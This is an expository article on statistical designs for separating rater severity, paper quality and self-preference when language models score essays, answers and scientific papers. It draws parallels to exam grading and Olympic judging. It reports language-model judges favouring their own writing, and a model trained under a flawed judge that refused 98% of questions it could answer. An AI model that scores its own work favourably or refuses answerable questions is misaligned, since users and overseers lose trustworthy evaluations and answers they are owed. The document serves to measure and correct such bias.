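# Paired-comparison designs for separating rater effects, paper effects and self-preference in evaluation by language models

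## Model judges and the parts of a score

A model judge is a large language model (LLM) that rates work. It receives an essay, a chatbot's answer or a scientific paper, with instructions on what to look for, and returns a score or picks the better of two candidates. Researchers usually call this "LLM-as-a-judge". Model judges became common because human raters are slow and expensive, and because open-ended writing has no answer key for a program to check. Much of what they rate comes from other language models, and some comes from the same model that rates it.

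A high score may reflect good work, a lenient rater, or a rater that favors its own writing. Paired-comparison designs arrange who scores what so that an analyst can at least partly separate these explanations using the scores. Here, a rater is the human or model that gives a score. The work being scored is called a paper, or an answer if a chatbot wrote it, and its author is the person or model that wrote it.

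### Where model judges work

The practice got its name from chatbot rankings. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) wrote 80 two-turn questions on subjects from travel writing to algebra, collected answers from six models, and asked language models and 58 human experts which answers were better. Excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 85% of votes, while the experts agreed with each other on 81%. Results like these made model judges respectable, and researchers now use them on much harder material. *Into the Unknown* (2026), a benchmark of AI agents on open scientific problems, uses OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra as its default judge.

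Judges are also used in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its outputs. A judge can supply the reward when no reference answer is available. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained one small model on medical and scientific questions with five different judges, and the choice of judge alone made scores vary substantially. A judge's peculiarities can also pass into the trained model. Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, describe a judge that rejected eleven of the twelve correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with this judge then refused 98% of new questions about such capitals, although it answered 94% of them correctly when the experimenters blocked "I don't know" as a reply.

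Reviewing scientific papers is a more recent use. Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues (2026) report in *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* that an AI system reviewed all 22,977 papers in the full review phase of the AAAI-26 conference in less than a day, for under a dollar each. Those reviews gave no scores and replaced no human reviewer. Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) report in *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* that the organisers of Agents4Science went further and had three models score every paper. Some researchers now choose a judge unrelated to the model that wrote the text. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, had Claude Opus 4.8 write reviews and GPT-5.5 choose between those and human ones, so that writer and judge "share no lineage". The judge could still favour another AI model's prose, so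 King and Worthington also rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style as a test.

### Scores and choices

Judges give verdicts in two main formats. In absolute scoring, the judge sees one answer and gives it a number, often from 1 to 10. In pairwise choice, it sees two answers to the same question and names the better one or declares a tie.

Absolute scores require only one reading per answer, but Zheng and colleagues warned that they probably shift more than pairwise choices do when the judge model changes. The number of pairs grows quickly as models are added, from 15 for six models to 190 for twenty. Pairwise choices also depend on the order of presentation. When Zheng and colleagues showed judges two very similar answers and then swapped their order, GPT-4 gave the same verdict 65% of the time and Claude-v1, an early Anthropic model, only 23.8%. The usual remedy is to ask twice, once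 in each order, and average the verdicts or count a reversal as a tie.

### An 8 and a 6

Suppose a model gives its own papers 8 out of 10 on average and a rival's papers 6. Its papers may be better, in which case any competent reader would also score them higher, or the model may favour itself, and a neutral reader would find the two groups equally good.

Another possible explanation is that raters of different severity scored the two groups. Severity is how low a rater scores on average compared with other raters of the same papers; its opposite is leniency. In a large evaluation, some raters read only part of the collection. If a stricter second judge scored many of the rival's papers, that judge's severity would lower the rival's average, regardless of the papers themselves or anyone's favouritism. When one model has scored every paper in both groups, its severity moves both averages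 equally and can't explain a difference between them. But if a sceptic checks the 8 by showing the same papers to another judge, who gives them a 6, the second judge may simply be stricter.

Model judges can differ widely in severity. In *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026), six AI reviewers rated the same 150 papers, and their average scores in one condition ranged from 3.95 to 8.43.

### The parts of a score

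The three explanations correspond to three parts of a score. In words, a score is the overall average, plus a paper effect, plus a severity term for the rater, plus an interaction of rater and author, plus noise. As a formula, for the score Y that rater r gives to paper p by author a:

Y(r, p) = μ + q(p) + s(r) + g(r, a) + e(r, p)

- μ is the average over all raters and papers, say 7. Every other term is a departure from it.
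- q(p) is the paper effect, the part of the score that every rater gives the same paper. If a paper has an unusually careful experiment and all the raters reward it with an extra point, q is +1.
- s(r) is the severity term. Its sign is such that a lenient rater adds points: a judge that scores everything half a point above its fellow raters has s = +0.5, and a strict one has a negative s.
- g(r, a) is the interaction, the part that depends on the combination of rater and author and is left when severity and the paper effect are gone. A judge that gives its own papers a point more than its leniency and their quality explain has g = +1 for itself.
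- e(r, p) is noise, such as the half point that comes or goes when the same judge reads the same paper again.

The term g includes self-preference, which arises when r and a are the same model. It also includes family preference, the same extra credit for related models from the same developer, and any penalty a judge may apply to one particular rival. With an average of 7, the 8 and the 6 could equally come from paper effects of +1 and −1, interactions of +1 and −1, or severity terms of +1 and −1 for two different raters.

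Noise differs a good deal between judges. In *Into the Unknown*, two judges each graded the same submissions four times. GPT-6 Astra gave the same overall grade all four times to 86.5% of the submissions, while Claude Opus 5.5 did so for 57.7%. Averaging more scores reduces this noise but doesn't correct for a judge's strictness.

Psychologists have long split judgments in this way. *Maximum likelihood estimation of a social relations structural equation model* describes the social relations model, which is used when every member of a group rates every other. If the ratings measure liking, the model divides each one into a grand mean, a perceiver effect (how much the rater likes people in general), a target effect (how much people in general like the person rated) and a relationship effect (the liking specific to that pair). If raters score authors' work instead, the relationship effect is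 the interaction between rater and author.

Other papers divide the score differently or reverse the sign of the rater effect. In *CyclicJudge*, Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026) give each judge a signed offset from the panel's average, much like s(r), but leave all interactions in the residual noise, so self-preference has no separate term. They also point out that a bias shared by the whole panel is absorbed into the average. The same caution applies to q(p): if every rater slightly overvalues long answers, length will be counted as quality. The many-facet Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, uses the opposite sign. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (2026) fits that model to human and model raters, subtracting severity from quality, so a higher value means a stricter rater.

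A lenient judge can give every answer a 9, but it cannot let both answers in a pair win. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) uses a design in which judges give exactly one unit of support per comparison. Every judge therefore gives the same total, and the severity term drops out of the formula. The quality and interaction terms remain, and are as hard to separate as before.

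### The first reports of self-preference

Zheng and colleagues looked for self-preference in 2023 under the name "self-enhancement bias". They compared the win rates of six models under different judges with the win rates human voters gave them. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than the human one, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But the same judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and there were few data, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that the study "cannot determine" whether the bias exists. Later papers often cite the figures as the discovery of self-preference anyway. Zheng and colleagues also recognised that a controlled experiment would be hard, because nobody can easily rewrite an answer in another model's style without also changing how good it is.

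*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024) gave stronger evidence of self-preference. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarised news articles from two collections, XSUM and CNN/DailyMail. Each model then judged its own summaries against those of the other two models and of human writers, without being told the sources, both by giving absolute scores and by choosing between pairs. For absolute scores, the paper divided a judge's score for its own summary by the sum of its scores for the two summaries, so a 3 for itself and a 2 for the rival gives 0.6, and 0.5 means indifference. In pairwise choice, GPT-4 reached 0.71 on XSUM and 0.91 on CNN/DailyMail, GPT-3.5 reached 0.58 and 0.43, and Llama 2 stayed within about 0.01 of indifference. The paper mainly examined whether a model prefers its own text because it recognises it. Training the models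 to recognise their own summaries raised their preference for them, roughly linearly with their ability to recognise them.

GPT-4's summaries may have been better. In 900 comparisons, human readers chose them over GPT-3.5's in 57% of cases and over Llama 2's in 63%. Panickssery and colleagues argued that GPT-4 preferred its own summaries by much more than this modest lead. That is a fair reading, though they acknowledged that they had not controlled for quality with ground-truth labels. Their other argument does not rely on human readers. For a pair of models, the two self-preference scores added up to more than 1, so on some of the articles each model preferred its own summary to the other's, and at least one of those choices must have been wrong.

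The simpler comparison, between a judge's scores for its own text and its scores for other models' text, mixes quality with bias. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) points out that a judge may rate its own text higher because the text is better. A weak model that favours itself can also look fair, because its bias offsets the lower scores its writing should receive.

Later work tried to separate self-preference from answer quality. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used human scores as the measure of quality in a regression and estimated how much each judge added to the scores of its own answers. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* tried to separate self-preference from poor judging by comparing a judge's votes on its own answers with its votes on another model's. Only 51% of the examples in earlier findings remained statistically significant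 under this comparison.

### Two directions of pairing

Spiliopoulou and colleagues sort the earlier studies by what they compared. Their division gives the two basic comparisons behind every design in this field. An analyst can hold the rater fixed and change the author, or hold the paper fixed and change the rater.

Zhu and colleagues had five models answer the MT-Bench questions and then had each model score all the answers from 1 to 10. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave its own answers 8.52 and those of Qwen 2.5 7B, a much smaller model, 5.99. Claude's severity affects both scores equally, so it cannot explain the 2.53-point gap. The gap still combines the difference in quality with any points Claude adds to its own score or takes off Qwen's.

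Qwen gave its own answers 8.02, while Claude gave them 5.99. Both judges scored the same texts, so quality cannot explain the gap of 2.03. The gap combines the difference in severity between the two judges with any bias either has for or against Qwen's writing in particular. It would be hasty to conclude that Qwen favours itself, since it gave all five models between 7.87 and 8.02 and seems to have barely distinguished between their answers.

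The verdict on a model can depend on whether a comparison holds the judge or the answers fixed. Awuni and colleagues studied family preference in four families of open-weight models, using judges that saw a sibling's answers but never their own. When they held the judge fixed and compared its support for different families, they got a bias of 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, a model family from the Chinese company 01.AI. Across the four families, this measure had a correlation of 0.95 with the general strength of the models. When they held the answers fixed and compared judges, they got 0.076 for both. Qwen's higher bias on the first measure came largely from the quality of its answers, while Yi's weaker answers had hidden its bias. These were pairwise choices, which a judge's severity does not affect. With absolute scores, comparing judges brings in differences in severity, and removing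 both severity and quality takes a two-by-two contrast, which subtracts one such difference from another.

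## How scoring the same paper twice measures a rater's severity

When two raters score the same paper, both scores contain the same paper effect, and subtracting one score from the other removes it. For raters A and B and a paper p by author a:

Y(A, p) − Y(B, p) = [s(A) − s(B)] + [g(A, a) − g(B, a)] + [e(A, p) − e(B, p)]

The overall average and the paper's quality cancel. Over many papers, the noise in the last bracket averages towards zero, and the mean difference, called the paired difference, estimates how much more lenient A is than B. The middle bracket is zero if neither rater treats any author specially. If A wrote some of the papers and favours its own work, that extra credit will look like leniency.

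*How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) compares the scores that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, gave the same 276 finance papers, with each score averaged over four readings. For originality, GPT-4o averaged 8.31 and GPT-5 averaged 8.02, so GPT-5 was stricter by 0.29 points, more than seven times the likely chance error. Their average overall scores, both about 82, differed by only 0.01. But GPT-5 gave the higher overall score to 57.6% of the papers and the lower to 40.6%, so the gaps must have been larger, on average, where it scored lower. Two raters with the same average severity can therefore disagree about most papers.

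### Severity is always relative

A paired difference gives the gap between two raters but not the severity of either one alone. Suppose rater A averages 7 and rater B averages 5 on the same papers. B is two points too strict if the papers deserve a 7, but A is two points too lenient if they deserve a 5. In the formula, adding any constant k to every paper effect and subtracting k from every severity term leaves each predicted score unchanged.

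*Calibration with confidence* (MacKay, Kenna and colleagues, 2017), which presents a method for panels of assessors, sets the zero point by the convention that the raters' severity terms add up to zero. A then gets +1 and B gets −1. Zero is the average severity of this panel, so if a very harsh third rater joins, A and B both come out as more lenient even though their scores haven't changed. Another convention sets the human raters at zero. A and B differ by two points under either convention.

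### What shared papers gain in precision

Having two raters score the same papers removes one source of error from the estimated difference in their severity. If each rater instead scores a random selection from one pool, the difference between their average scores is still right on average, but one rater may happen to get better papers.

Suppose each rater scores 100 papers, the papers' quality has a standard deviation of 1.5 points, and each score carries noise with a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error, the typical size of the chance error in the estimated gap, is then:

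- different papers: √[2 × (1.5² + 0.8²) / 100] ≈ 0.24
- the same papers: √[2 × 0.8² / 100] ≈ 0.11

A true gap of 0.3 points would be hard to tell from chance if the raters scored different papers (1.25 standard errors) and fairly clear if they scored the same ones (2.65). To get the standard error down to 0.11 with different papers, each rater would have to read about 450. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, recommends paired comparisons for the same reason.

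The noise here includes variation between readings and any lasting opinion a rater has of a paper that the other rater doesn't share. Repeated readings of the same paper don't average out such opinions, but using more papers reduces both kinds of noise.

### Crossed, nested and linked designs

In a crossed design, every rater scores every paper, so any two raters have scored the same papers. Language models are cheap enough to make this routine. Human panels usually have to divide the papers among raters, and how they divide them determines which raters an analyst can compare.

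The worst arrangement is a nested design, in which each group of raters scores its own papers and none of the others'. Winsteps' *Subset reconnection*, part of the manual for the rating-analysis program Facets, gives an example in which pairs of judges rate separate groups of scientists. Betty gets the highest score. She may be the best of the scientists or may have had the most lenient judges, and no calculation on these scores can determine which. This is because an analyst can now add the constant k to the papers of only one group and subtract it from that group's raters, which changes every comparison between groups by k without changing any comparison within a group.

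In a linked design, raters share only some of their papers. If A and B share some papers, and B and C share others, the severity gap between A and C is the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. MacKay and colleagues prove that, once the zero is fixed, the severities have a unique solution exactly when a chain of shared papers connects every rater to every other. Longer chains give less precise estimates. With 100 separate papers behind each link, and the noise assumed above, the standard error for the gap between A and C is 0.16, compared with 0.11 for a single link.

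Linking can greatly reduce the number of ratings needed. Winsteps' *Judging Plans and Experimental Designs* describes a crossed plan with 1,152 ratings of American school essays and a reduced plan that keeps everything connected with 180, at some loss of precision. But a missing link can go unnoticed. *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')* analysed 142,030 marks from a British clinical examination for physicians and could place all the examiners on one scale, but the data from two consecutive sittings alone split into 19 unconnected groups.

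The best fix is to have some raters score papers from both groups. If it is too late for that, Winsteps' *Subset connectedness* suggests treating the groups as equal in average quality. This is reasonable if the groups were formed at random, but it brings back the larger standard error. Some panels instead shift every rater's scores to the same average. MacKay and colleagues object that one rater's papers may have been better than another's, in which case the shift would unfairly lower their scores.

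Correcting for severity also improves the papers' scores. MacKay and colleagues simulated 3,000 pieces of work and 15 assessors on a 100-point scale. With two assessors per piece, simple averages missed the true value by about 10 points. Reducing the error to six points took more than six assessors per piece with simple averages, but two or three with averages corrected for severity.

### The many-facet Rasch model

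Subtracting scores assumes that a strict rater takes the same number of points off every paper. On a short scale this can't be true at the ends: a terrible paper gets a 1 from the strict rater and a 1 from the lenient one. The many-facet Rasch model expresses severity in odds instead of points. For two neighbouring scores, k − 1 and k, it gives the odds that the rater chooses the higher:

log [P(k) / P(k − 1)] = quality of the paper − severity of the rater − threshold of k

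Higher severity means a stricter rater, and the threshold is the difficulty of the step up to score k. If the threshold is 0 and a paper has quality 1, a rater of severity 0 chooses the higher score 73% of the time, because the odds are e¹, or about 2.7 to 1. A rater of severity 1 chooses it 50% of the time. For an outstanding paper of quality 4, the same two raters choose the higher score 98% and 95% of the time. One unit of severity therefore matters much more in the middle of the scale than near the top.

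Analysts can add further terms, such as one for how hard it is to get high marks on each criterion. The model is most useful when each rater marks only a small share of the papers but the raters overlap enough to be compared, as in large examinations. It also helps when scores cluster near one end of the scale. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by Thomas Eckes on language tests, presents the model as a way to adjust for whether candidates happened to get a severe or lenient rater.

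Fitting the model can reveal problems that averages hide. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) fitted it to nine language models' answers to a hate speech questionnaire about social media comments. For the questions on dehumanisation, violence and genocide, the thresholds were out of order, meaning that a stronger answer did not reliably require a more hateful comment. The language models still agreed well with one another on most questions, including the one on violence.

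Removing severity doesn't make raters agree about quality. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* fitted the model separately to the scores that eight human raters and 17 language models gave the same 1,600 news summaries. The two sets of quality estimates correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the analysis included only the three human experts and the seven larger models.

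When the design is crossed and scores are spread over a long scale, simple differences between raters' scores usually measure severity as well as the model does. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, calls the model "a convenience, not a rescue" for such data, after finding that both methods ranked the raters in the same order of severity on the same essays.

### An audit of twelve essay judges

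In an August 2026 audit, Sunkavalli applied the crossed design thoroughly to model judges, fixing the hypotheses and main analyses before collecting any scores. The twelve judges were six Claude models from Anthropic, three Nova models from Amazon, two Llama models from Meta, and one Qwen model. All twelve scored 977 Portuguese practice essays for the ENEM, Brazil's national school-leaving examination, on its scale from 0 to 1,000. Eleven also scored 1,400 English essays from a public collection called ASAP; the twelfth, Claude Sonnet 4, became unavailable midway. Each judge scored each essay at least three times, and the audit cost about $460. Students wrote the essays, so no judge could favour its own work.

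Sunkavalli set the human score of the Portuguese essays at zero. Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above it and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 below, a spread of 219 points. The other ten judges averaged between these two, all below the human score. Yet the judges' correlations with the human scores ranged from 0.47 to 0.56. A correlation does not change when a rater takes the same number of points off every essay, so choosing a judge by correlation would not have revealed its severity.

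Two trained people had scored each English essay, so the judges can be compared with human raters. The human raters' average severity differed by at most 1% of the scale, while the judges' ranged over 15% to 33% of it. Eleven judges will naturally cover a wider range than two people, but the standard deviation of their severity was also 8 to 15 times as large.

Severity accounted for 16.7% of the variance in the Portuguese scores. The essays and their set topics accounted for 60.2%, judges' opinions of individual essays for 14.3%, and differences between readings by the same judge for 7.8%. When Sunkavalli reworded the instructions, the order of severity was stable in Portuguese but much less so in English, so a severity estimate made with one set of instructions may not apply to another.

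A model's severity may not carry over to its next version either. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was 133 points stricter than Sonnet 4.5, and Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was 125 points more lenient than Nova Lite. All five version changes in the audit shifted severity by more than chance would explain. Agreement with the human scores also changed in four of the five, contrary to Sunkavalli's prediction that it would stay the same. Sunkavalli's second prediction, that correcting for severity would reorder a ranking of the judges by agreement, also failed, because no reversal was larger than chance could produce.

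To detect version changes, Sunkavalli proposes treating the old and new versions of a model as two raters, having both score the same 20 essays, and taking the paired difference. This detected four of the five changes with a probability of at least 86%. The differences on single essays had standard deviations of 47 to 104 points, so the standard error of the mean difference over 20 essays is between 11 and 23 points. The remaining change, a 19-point shift from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6, is too small to detect reliably with 20 essays and needs about 100.

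Sunkavalli tested this monitor and a calibration method after finishing the planned analyses, so these results are exploratory. The calibration method used up to 100 essays with human scores to estimate each judge's average offset, then subtracted it from that judge's scores. On other essays, the judges' typical error fell from 191 points to 160. Calibrating on only ten essays reduced it to 167.

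That is a modest gain for a correction that removes the largest rater effect in the data. One constant per judge cannot correct the remaining disagreement about particular essays. With a pass mark of 600, Nova Lite wrongly failed 56% of all essays before calibration, judged against the human scores. Calibration cut this to 10%, but Nova Lite then wrongly passed another 16%, so about a quarter of the essays were still misclassified. The human scores came from correction websites that don't document their raters, and some of the remaining error must be theirs. In the English material, the judges' severity relative to people also varied with essay quality. They were harsher on better essays in two of the four sets and harsher on worse essays in one.

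### Three reviewers at Agents4Science

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference for papers written mainly by AI, applied the crossed design to scientific reviewing. The organisers, Bianchi and colleagues, report that they received 315 submissions, rejected 62 as incomplete, and had three models review each of the remaining 253. Their counts are preferable to those in news coverage, which differ slightly. Science News' *A conference just tested AI agents' ability to do science* gives 314 submissions, and Scimex, a science news site, gives 254 remaining after the first cut.

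On a scale from 1 to 6, GPT-5 gave an average score of 2.30, Claude Sonnet 4 gave 3.0 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave 4.23. Because they scored the same papers, the 1.93-point gap between GPT-5 and Gemini does not come from differences in the papers' quality. Relative to the panel's average, the three models' averages are −0.88, −0.18 and +1.05. Many submissions had more than one model among their authors, and part of each gap could come from judges giving their own writing higher scores.

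The reviewers' scores had an average pairwise correlation of 0.48, so they also disagreed a good deal about which papers were better. Submissions with an average of at least 4.0 went on to human experts. Because the same three reviewers scored every paper, no submission missed the cutoff because it was assigned GPT-5 instead of Gemini. But the choice of reviewers did affect how hard the cutoff was to reach. Replacing Gemini with a reviewer as strict as GPT-5 would have lowered the typical paper's average by 0.64 points.

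A newer Gemini model was also lenient. In *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?*, Camelo-Guerrero and Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) had GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 review the same 300 papers from ICLR, a machine learning conference. Gemini gave higher scores than either of the other models to rejected papers and to both grades of accepted papers. Whether GPT-5 appears strict depends on which raters it is compared with. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), it gave ICLR papers an average score of 6.8, below the 7.9 from a Llama and a Qwen model but 2.5 points above the human reviewers' average.

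### Two committees for one paper

In two different years, NeurIPS, another large machine learning conference, sent a random tenth of its submissions to two separate committees of human reviewers. The data resemble a paired comparison, but they were collected to measure how consistently committees decide, rather than how severe each reviewer is.

In 2014 the two committees disagreed on whether to accept 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues repeated the experiment in 2021 and found disagreement on 203 of 882 papers, or 23.0% (*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?*, 2023). Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35.1%. Of the papers one committee accepted, the other rejected about half. The two committees' average scores for a paper correlated at about 0.58.

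These figures measure inconsistency, which is the spread of the differences between committees. A rater's severity is the mean of such differences, and the experiments had no lasting rater whose severity could be measured. In 2021 the organisers drew a new pair of committees for each paper. In 2014 they divided the reviewers once, mostly at random, and the two halves were about equally strict, accepting 43 and 44 papers, but they disagreed on a quarter of the papers they both reviewed.

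Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, estimated the severity of individual reviewers using all of the roughly 6,000 reviews from 2014, in which reviewers had several papers each and papers had several reviewers. The estimated variance was 1.28 for the paper effect, 0.24 for reviewer severity, and 1.27 for opinions particular to one reviewer and one paper, so severity accounted for about 9% of the total. Most of the inconsistency came from reviewers who saw different merits in the same paper, and no correction for severity would have removed it.

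Even if the committees had agreed, they could still have been wrong. Cortes and Lawrence imagine two committees that both choose papers by the number of references, so their decisions are consistent but wrong. Subtracting one rater's score from another's can't reveal a shared bias either, because if both raters favour the same author to the same degree, the bias cancels out.

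## Self-preference as an interaction between rater and author

Self-preference is the interaction term g(r, a) in the formula for the parts of a score when the rater r and the author a are the same model. For a judge A, it is the number of points A adds to a paper because A wrote it, beyond the points A adds to every paper and the points every rater adds to A's papers.

An interaction is the difference between the actual score and the score predicted by adding the rater and paper effects to the overall average. Suppose the average score is 6, model A is one point more lenient than the average rater, and A's papers are one point better than the average paper. A's predicted score for its own papers is then 8. That could be the highest average in the table even without self-preference. If A gave its papers a 9, the extra point would be the interaction.

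Audits of social bias in language models often don't compare a group's result with the sum of the separate biases that apply to it. Under a common rule, an audit reports a special bias against Muslim women, for example, if a model's answers about them lie further from the norm than its answers about women or about Muslims. Separate biases against women and against Muslims can add up to satisfy that rule without any interaction. Rahul, Jalihal and colleagues (2026), in *LLM GerryMandering*, applied the rule to 150 artificial datasets built to contain no interactions, and it flagged an average of 66 groups out of 738. Their own test, which compares each group with the sum of the separate effects, flagged an average of 0.09.

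### The two-by-two contrast

The smallest design that isolates an interaction has two models, A and B. Each writes some papers, and each scores all the papers, which gives four averages. Let AB stand for the average score that judge A gives B's papers, with the judge first and the author second. Comparing the two judges on A's papers, and then on B's papers, gives:

AA − BA = [s(A) − s(B)] + [g(A, A) − g(B, A)]

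AB − BB = [s(A) − s(B)] + [g(A, B) − g(B, B)]

The papers' quality cancels in each line, as in any paired difference. The severity gap is the same in both lines, so subtracting the second from the first removes it too:

AA + BB − AB − BA = g(A, A) + g(B, B) − g(A, B) − g(B, A)

This is the two-by-two contrast. It contains only interactions, plus noise that shrinks as the number of papers grows.

Suppose the four averages are these:

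| | A's papers | B's papers |
|---|---|---|
| Judge A | 7.0 | 6.0 |
| Judge B | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Judge A scores A's papers 1.5 points higher than judge B does, but scores B's papers only 0.5 points higher. The contrast is the difference between these two gaps, 1.0 points. If each model wrote 100 papers and the noise in each score has a standard deviation of 0.8, as in the earlier examples, the standard error of the contrast is √[4 × 0.8² / 100] = 0.16. The contrast is therefore more than six standard errors from zero. Its standard error is larger than the 0.11 for a severity gap measured on 100 papers because the contrast combines the noise from two such gaps.

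The contrast also adds together the self-preference of two judges. If A and B each give their own papers an extra half point, the contrast is 1.0, so reading it as the self-preference of a typical judge doubles the true figure.

### Several explanations for one number

The contrast of 1.0 shows that the judges treat the two authors differently, if the parts of a score really do add up. It doesn't show which judge is responsible. A may favour itself by a point, or B may. Either judge may instead take a point off its rival's papers. All of these produce exactly the same four averages, but they imply different things about the papers and the judges' severity:

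| What the judges do | How much better A's papers are | How much more lenient A is |
|---|---|---|
| A adds 1 point to its own papers | 0 | 0.5 |
| B adds 1 point to its own papers | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| A takes 1 point off B's papers | 0 | 1.5 |
| B takes 1 point off A's papers | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Each adds 0.5 to its own papers | 0.5 | 1.0 |

If A is the biased judge, the two groups of papers are equally good and B is right to score them equally. If B is the biased judge, A's papers really are a point better and B's bias hides the difference. The scores fit both explanations, and scoring more papers wouldn't show which is right. The four averages can determine only four quantities: the overall average, the quality gap, the severity gap and the contrast. They can't also determine how much of the contrast comes from each judge.

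Statistical software usually divides the contrast between the judges by making the interactions sum to zero for every judge and every author. Here that gives +0.25 for each judge on its own papers and −0.25 for each judge on its rival's. The convention would produce this even split from any data with a contrast of 1.0, including data in which B is perfectly fair, so the estimates don't show that both judges favour their own papers and mark down their rival's.

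### What a third judge adds

Now let a third judge, C, which wrote none of the papers, score them all. If C treats A and B alike, the difference between its average scores for A's papers and B's papers is the quality gap, however strict C is. If C is very strict and gives both groups a 4.0, the papers are equally good, so judge B was right to score them equally and the whole contrast comes from A. If C instead gives A's papers 4.5 and B's 3.5, the whole contrast comes from B.

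C needs to be neutral only between A and B, so it may overrate both as long as it does so equally. But if C is related to A, or was trained on A's outputs, it may score A's papers too high. Suppose the papers are equally good, A adds 1.0 to its own, B adds nothing to its own, and C adds 0.4 to A's. The analyst will then conclude that A's papers are 0.4 better, and will attribute only 0.6 of the contrast to A's self-preference and the other 0.4 to B's. The two figures still add up to 1.0, so the analyst can't detect the mistake from the scores. Using several judges helps if their biases differ, but not if they share the same bias.

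Even with a perfectly neutral C, the analyst needs papers by another author, D, which A isn't expected to favour or penalise, to tell whether A favours itself or penalises B. Suppose C gives A's and B's papers 6.0 each, so that A's scores are one point above C's for its own papers and equal to C's for B's. If A's scores for D's papers also equal C's, A is adding a point to its own papers. If they are a point above C's, A is taking a point off B's papers.

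Scores alone cannot show whether a judge favors its own papers or penalizes everyone else's, however many neutral judges and authors are included. A judge that takes a point off every paper except its own gives the same scores as one that is a point stricter on every paper but then adds a point to its own. Whether we call the difference self-preference or hostility to everyone else therefore depends on the choice of zero point, as it did with severity.

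### Favouring one's own group or penalising others

Economists faced the same problem in research on discrimination. If white employers pay white workers more than equally productive black workers, they may be overpaying one group or underpaying the other, and the pay gap alone doesn't show which. In *Endophilia or Exophobia*, Feld, Salamanca and Hamermesh (2016) used an experiment on exam grading to separate favouring one's own group, which they call endophilia, from penalising other groups, which they call exophobia.

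The experiment took place at Maastricht University in June 2012, where many of the students and staff were German or Dutch. Invigilators put yellow sheets on the desks in the first three rows of each block, telling those students to write only their ID number. Students were seated by ID number, which made assignment to this blind group close to random. The data covered 1,495 exams from 25 courses, marked by 42 graders, with 452 students in the blind group and 1,043 in the visible group. About a fifth of the blind group wrote their names anyway, and the analysis kept them in the group they had been assigned to.

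The design compares German students whose names are visible with German students whose names are hidden, so differences between nationalities in ability or writing style cancel out. A visible name raised a student's score by 0.165 standard deviations when the grader had the same nationality, enough to move a student from the middle of the class to the 57th percentile. When the nationalities differed, a visible name raised the score only very slightly. The gap therefore came from favouritism, with no sign of a penalty for foreigners.

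This relies on graders treating nameless exams neutrally, which serves the same purpose as a neutral third judge. Feld and colleagues worked out what happens if they don't. Suppose half the students share the grader's nationality, and the grader gives compatriots 0.2 extra and penalises nobody. A calculating grader would add 0.1 to a nameless exam, since there is an even chance that a compatriot wrote it. Revealing the name then raises a compatriot's score by 0.1 and lowers a foreigner's by 0.1. The analyst sees equal amounts of favouritism and penalty, although the grader only favoured compatriots. The total of 0.2 is still right, but the analyst can't tell how much of it is favouritism and how much is penalty, as in the two-by-two contrast.

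If all graders behaved like this, the share of compatriots among the students would determine the ratio between the two changes. Feld and colleagues tested that ratio and rejected it, with p-values of 0.053 for nationality and 0.027 for gender. They call this very strong evidence, which seems overstated for nationality. The favouritism stays statistically significant even if up to half of the graders guess in this way, which is a better reason for confidence.

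Graders also differed widely around this average. They favoured compatriots only when they had not taught the student, and the graders with the worst teaching ratings from students raised a mid-ranked compatriot to the 67th percentile.

Removing names is less likely to create a neutral baseline for language models. In experiments by Panickssery and colleagues, GPT-4 preferred its own summaries without being told which they were. If a judge recognises its own writing, its blind scores may already include some self-preference, which a comparison with scores for labelled papers would miss. Feld and colleagues noted the same risk with handwriting and expected it to make both of their estimates too small.

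### Nationality on Olympic panels

Sports judging provides some of the oldest data of this kind. Several judges from different countries score the same dive or ski jump, so comparing their scores cancels out the quality of the performance. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, found that judges at the Winter Olympics scored athletes from their own countries higher than the other judges did. The judges seemed to adjust this bias according to the stakes, how closely people were watching, and how subjective the element was.

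The comparison has to allow for severity, because a lenient judge scores compatriots higher than the rest of the panel does, even without favouring them. Fox News' *Removing Judges' Bias Proves to Be Olympic-Size Challenge* describes such a case, found by the statistician John Emerson, who published an analysis of the 2000 Olympic diving scores with Seltzer and Lin in 2009. One Chinese judge gave higher scores to everyone, but the judge's margins between divers tended to match the panel's, whichever countries the divers came from. The judge therefore had a large severity term and interactions close to zero.

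Many sports drop the highest and lowest scores, on the assumption that biased scores are extreme. The lenient Chinese judge's scores were more likely to be dropped than those of judges who did seem to favour a country. A strict judge can add half a point for every compatriot and still give scores near the middle of the panel's range.

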